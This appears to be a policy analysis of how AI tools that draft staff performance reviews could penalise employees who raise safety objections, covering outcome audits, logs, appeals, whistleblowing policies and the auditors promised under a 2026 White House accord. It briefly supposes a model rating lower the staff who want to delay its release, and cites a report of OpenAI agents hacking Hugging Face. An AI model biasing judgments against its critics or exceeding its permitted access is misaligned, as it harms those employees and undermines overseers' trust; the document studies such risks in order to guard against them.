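An auditor can learn more from a small group by comparing average scores instead of counting the worst ones. If the tool lowers every objector's score by the same amount, this comparison would detect the penalty in the example about 72 percent of the time with the same 15 people. It works less well if one vindictive manager causes the whole penalty. Pooling data across companies also helps. Six companies with 15 objectors each would have 90 in total, enough to detect the penalty about 96 percent of the time if all six had it. If only one did, data from the other five would dilute the result.

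The auditor should choose the "similar colleagues" by matching people on their rating, level and role before the researcher's objection. If her manager marked her down in June and moved her to a duller project after she objected, matching on her latest rating or current work would hide that harm. Even then, a gap is not proof of a penalty, since people who object may differ from their colleagues in other ways. A paired-record test on the same tool would help to show whether the objection itself was responsible.

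### Learning who objected without exposing them

An outcome audit needs a list of people who filed concerns, which a vindictive manager could use to punish them. One solution is for the compliance team to give the names to an outside auditor and for the personnel department to give the auditor the ratings. The auditor links the two, reports only totals and then destroys the list. Neither department sees the combined data.

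Totals can still reveal an individual's rating. Suppose the auditor reports in March that 3 of 15 objectors had low ratings, and in September that 4 of 16 did. If the earlier ratings have not changed, anyone who knows who the new objector is can work out that her rating was low. Reporting once a year, and never for groups below a minimum size, would reduce this risk, though a company with few objectors might then have nothing to report.

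Anonymous reporters are harder to include. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) provides a hotline that lets the company exchange messages with reporters without learning who they are. An auditor could use such a channel to ask reporters for their ratings, but those with bad ratings would probably be more willing to answer.

Most safety dissent never reaches a hotline. An auditor could have a language model search a year of messages for objections to releases, but the resulting list would be far more sensitive than the compliance team's, and it would include people who never meant to complain. A confidential survey run by the auditor would be safer, but it would miss people who don't trust the auditor, and they may have the most to report.

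### Changing what the tool can see and count

The easiest safeguard is to keep complaints, hotline reports and security investigations in a system that the review tool cannot search. This fails if the tool can find the same information elsewhere, such as in a copy of a report or in a chat message where a manager mentions "the security matter."

Separating the files can also hurt the researcher it is meant to protect, because the tool can no longer take into account that an investigation caused her low output. The personnel department could set the tool to leave out the affected weeks without giving a reason. It should mark those weeks with the same code it uses for medical leave or jury service, so that the gap does not single her out.

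Leaving out the weeks spent on safety work still treats that work as an absence. Giving credit for it would be better, but someone has to decide how much. The company could decide before the results are in, for example by counting a set of tests as four weeks' work whether or not they find a fault or delay the release. That would prevent a manager from discounting the work after an unwelcome finding. Setting these credits would take up senior safety staff's time, and some estimates would be wrong.

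Rewarding each fault found would be riskier, because a tester could report one fault as five. Neither method helps an engineer outside the safety team who spends a week on a danger nobody asked him to look for.

Ganz and Koch want the law to protect "duty speech", meaning warnings that are part of someone's job. Otherwise, employers may argue that a safety researcher who gave a warning was merely doing her job. A company could adopt the same rule, but it would have to be more careful when rating anyone on the safety team.

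### Logs and appeals

A useful log would contain the instructions, the model version, the documents retrieved and every draft, including any that the manager discarded in favour of a worse one. Because AI developers own their models, they can keep old versions and rerun past reviews on them. Most employers rely on a supplier's model, which the supplier may withdraw.

The log would cost little to store, but it would be a detailed file on every employee, and an employee who sues could demand to see it, so some company lawyers may prefer not to keep one. A manager can also avoid the log by pasting the record into a chatbot on a personal account. The log can deter people only if someone reads it, so the company would need to check a random sample after each review cycle.

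An appeal works best if it happens before the rating affects pay and the employee can see the draft and the documents behind it. If 4 percent of a staff of 5,000 appealed and each case took three hours, the company would spend 600 hours per review cycle, which is modest for its size. Evidence from call centres suggests that workers mind automated scores less when they can easily challenge them.

However, the employees with the most to fear may not appeal, because appealing means complaining again. To avoid depending on appeals, a company could automatically send every sharp fall in a rating to a reviewer outside the manager's chain of command. This would miss objectors whose ratings were already low or fell a little each year.

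### Outside review of dismissals

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she flatly denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. They add that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. An outsider would find it equally hard to rule retaliation out.

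An outside reviewer with access to the file could at least ask when the accusation first arose, who pursued it, and how the company handled similar accusations against people who had raised no objections. The review would be most useful before the dismissal. If the employee might be a security risk, the company could suspend her access during the review while still paying her in full.

Reviewing only the dismissals of known objectors would require a list of them, and might tempt employees who expect to lose their jobs to file a complaint first. Reviewing every dismissal of safety staff avoids both problems but leaves out objectors elsewhere in the company. The reviewer may also not be independent, since the company would choose and pay them. And a manager who knows that dismissals are reviewed may instead give an employee mediocre ratings for two years until they leave.

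### Banning some uses

Employers would lose almost nothing if some uses of AI were banned. For example, a company has no good reason to predict which employees will contact a regulator or sign an open letter. California's legislators removed a ban on such predictions from SB 947, but a company could still adopt its own. It could also forbid managers to use emotion scores or leak-tracing results when rating employees.

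Compliance with a ban is hard to check. A tool with no "sentiment score" can still describe someone as increasingly negative, and a manager can ask a general-purpose chatbot who on the team is likely to cause trouble. The company can block some of these requests and search its logs for others, but a ban alone relies mostly on people's willingness to follow it.

A stricter ban would stop a developer from using its own model to rate people who have criticised that model. There is less apparent reason to expect bias from a rival's model, but using one would mean sending a competitor staff records and unpublished test results. It would be more practical for the developer to use an older model of its own, or to run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. Either might still reproduce human prejudices against people who raise objections.

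### What the companies' whistleblowing policies promise

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only main AI developers known to have published any of their whistleblowing policies. The table draws on OpenAI's policy and two AIWI assessments, *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) and *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

| Company | Published policy | Concerns covered | Follow-up on retaliation or compliance |
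|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 pages, January 2026 | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that its AI could cause harm | Possible contact 30–45 days after some investigations close |
| Anthropic | Partial, December 2025 | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (its safety framework) | Monitoring and reviews of compliance, details unpublished |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | None as of January 2026 | Not public | Not public |

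As written, OpenAI's policy is broader than the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53. It would cover the researcher's memo even though the release was legal, and would protect an engineer or contractor who raised the same concern. But AIWI doubts that the policy binds the company.

OpenAI's policy defines retaliation to include demotion and reduced responsibilities, but makes a large exception for "honest feedback or performance management". Without some such exception, a single complaint would permanently protect an employee from criticism. But a low rating is performance management, and the policy gives no test for whether a rating is honest. A manager who sincerely trusts a skewed AI summary could call the resulting low rating honest.

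OpenAI's follow-up would probably miss the researcher as well. The company may contact people 30 to 45 days after an investigation into matters such as harassment or retaliation. Safety concerns go through a separate review, which OpenAI says is not a formal investigation, so the company might never contact her. Even if it did, and her case closed in mid-June, it would contact her by the end of July, five months before her annual rating. Following up just after the next performance review instead would take almost no extra effort.

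AIWI judged that OpenAI's new policy at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. It found no appeal process for people who report concerns and disagree with the outcome, and no information on how OpenAI monitors the system. It also found no explicit commitment to the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may make them anyway. An outcome audit would fit well in those reports.

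Anthropic's published policy is narrower and might not cover the researcher's memo if the company's safety framework allowed the release. Anthropic has not published the policies that cover other complaints. Reports under the published policy go to the executive in charge of the framework, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. Ganz and Koch recommend a channel independent of executive management, ideally under the board.

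Anthropic commits to "measure and verify compliance" through internal and external reviews, and AIWI credits it with being the first AI developer to do so publicly. Anthropic has not disclosed what those reviews include. If they covered the later ratings and assignments of employees who reported concerns, they would amount to an outcome audit.

Much less is known about the other companies' whistleblowing policies. In answers published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said it had a policy but kept it private. A private policy can still protect employees who have read it, but *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an open letter, cites interviews in which many insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting channels. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one responded with a cease-and-desist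 letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

None of these companies is known to publish regular figures on what happens to people who use its reporting channels, although many companies in other industries do. AIWI wants companies to track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the rate of retaliation. A retaliation rate would be hard to interpret at a company where only 15 people had filed reports, and it would leave out anyone who never realised that their complaint had affected their performance rating.

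AIWI also warns that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. That figure partly reflects how common internal reporting is among whistleblowers, since about 75 percent of successful SEC cases also began with an internal report.

### The auditors promised to the White House

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to receive the reports. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies agreed in December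 to hire the auditor by the end of the year "to monitor model safety".

On that wording, the auditors would not examine staff decisions, and they could fulfil the commitment without reading any performance reviews. The controls concern what models can do, whether they are aligned, and risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

There is still a reasonable case for examining AI-drafted staff reviews. The controls are supposed to monitor the alignment of models in use, including those that draft reviews. If a model gives lower ratings to people who want to delay its release, that is both an alignment fault and a personnel management fault. An auditor could run a paired-record test for this without learning any objector's name.

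The controls also depend on employees being willing to report when the controls fail. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. An auditor testing the controls would want to know how OpenAI handled those warnings, and could reasonably ask how it treated the employees who raised them.

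The auditors may have little power to make demands of the companies. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Koch (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that OpenAI's dismissal of its three safety researchers shows the danger of this approach. Koch leads AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protections, and the reason for the dismissals is still in dispute. But an auditor hired by a company will find it hard to investigate how that company treats its critics unless the contract provides for this.

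The contract could therefore give the auditor access to ratings, review-tool logs and the compliance team's list of reporters, and let the auditor report directly to the board committee. The companies have also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and these could require a paired-record test before any model helps to rate staff. If several companies hired the same auditor, it could pool data on their objectors and detect a penalty that none of them could find alone. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as an objection and on letting one firm hold the names.
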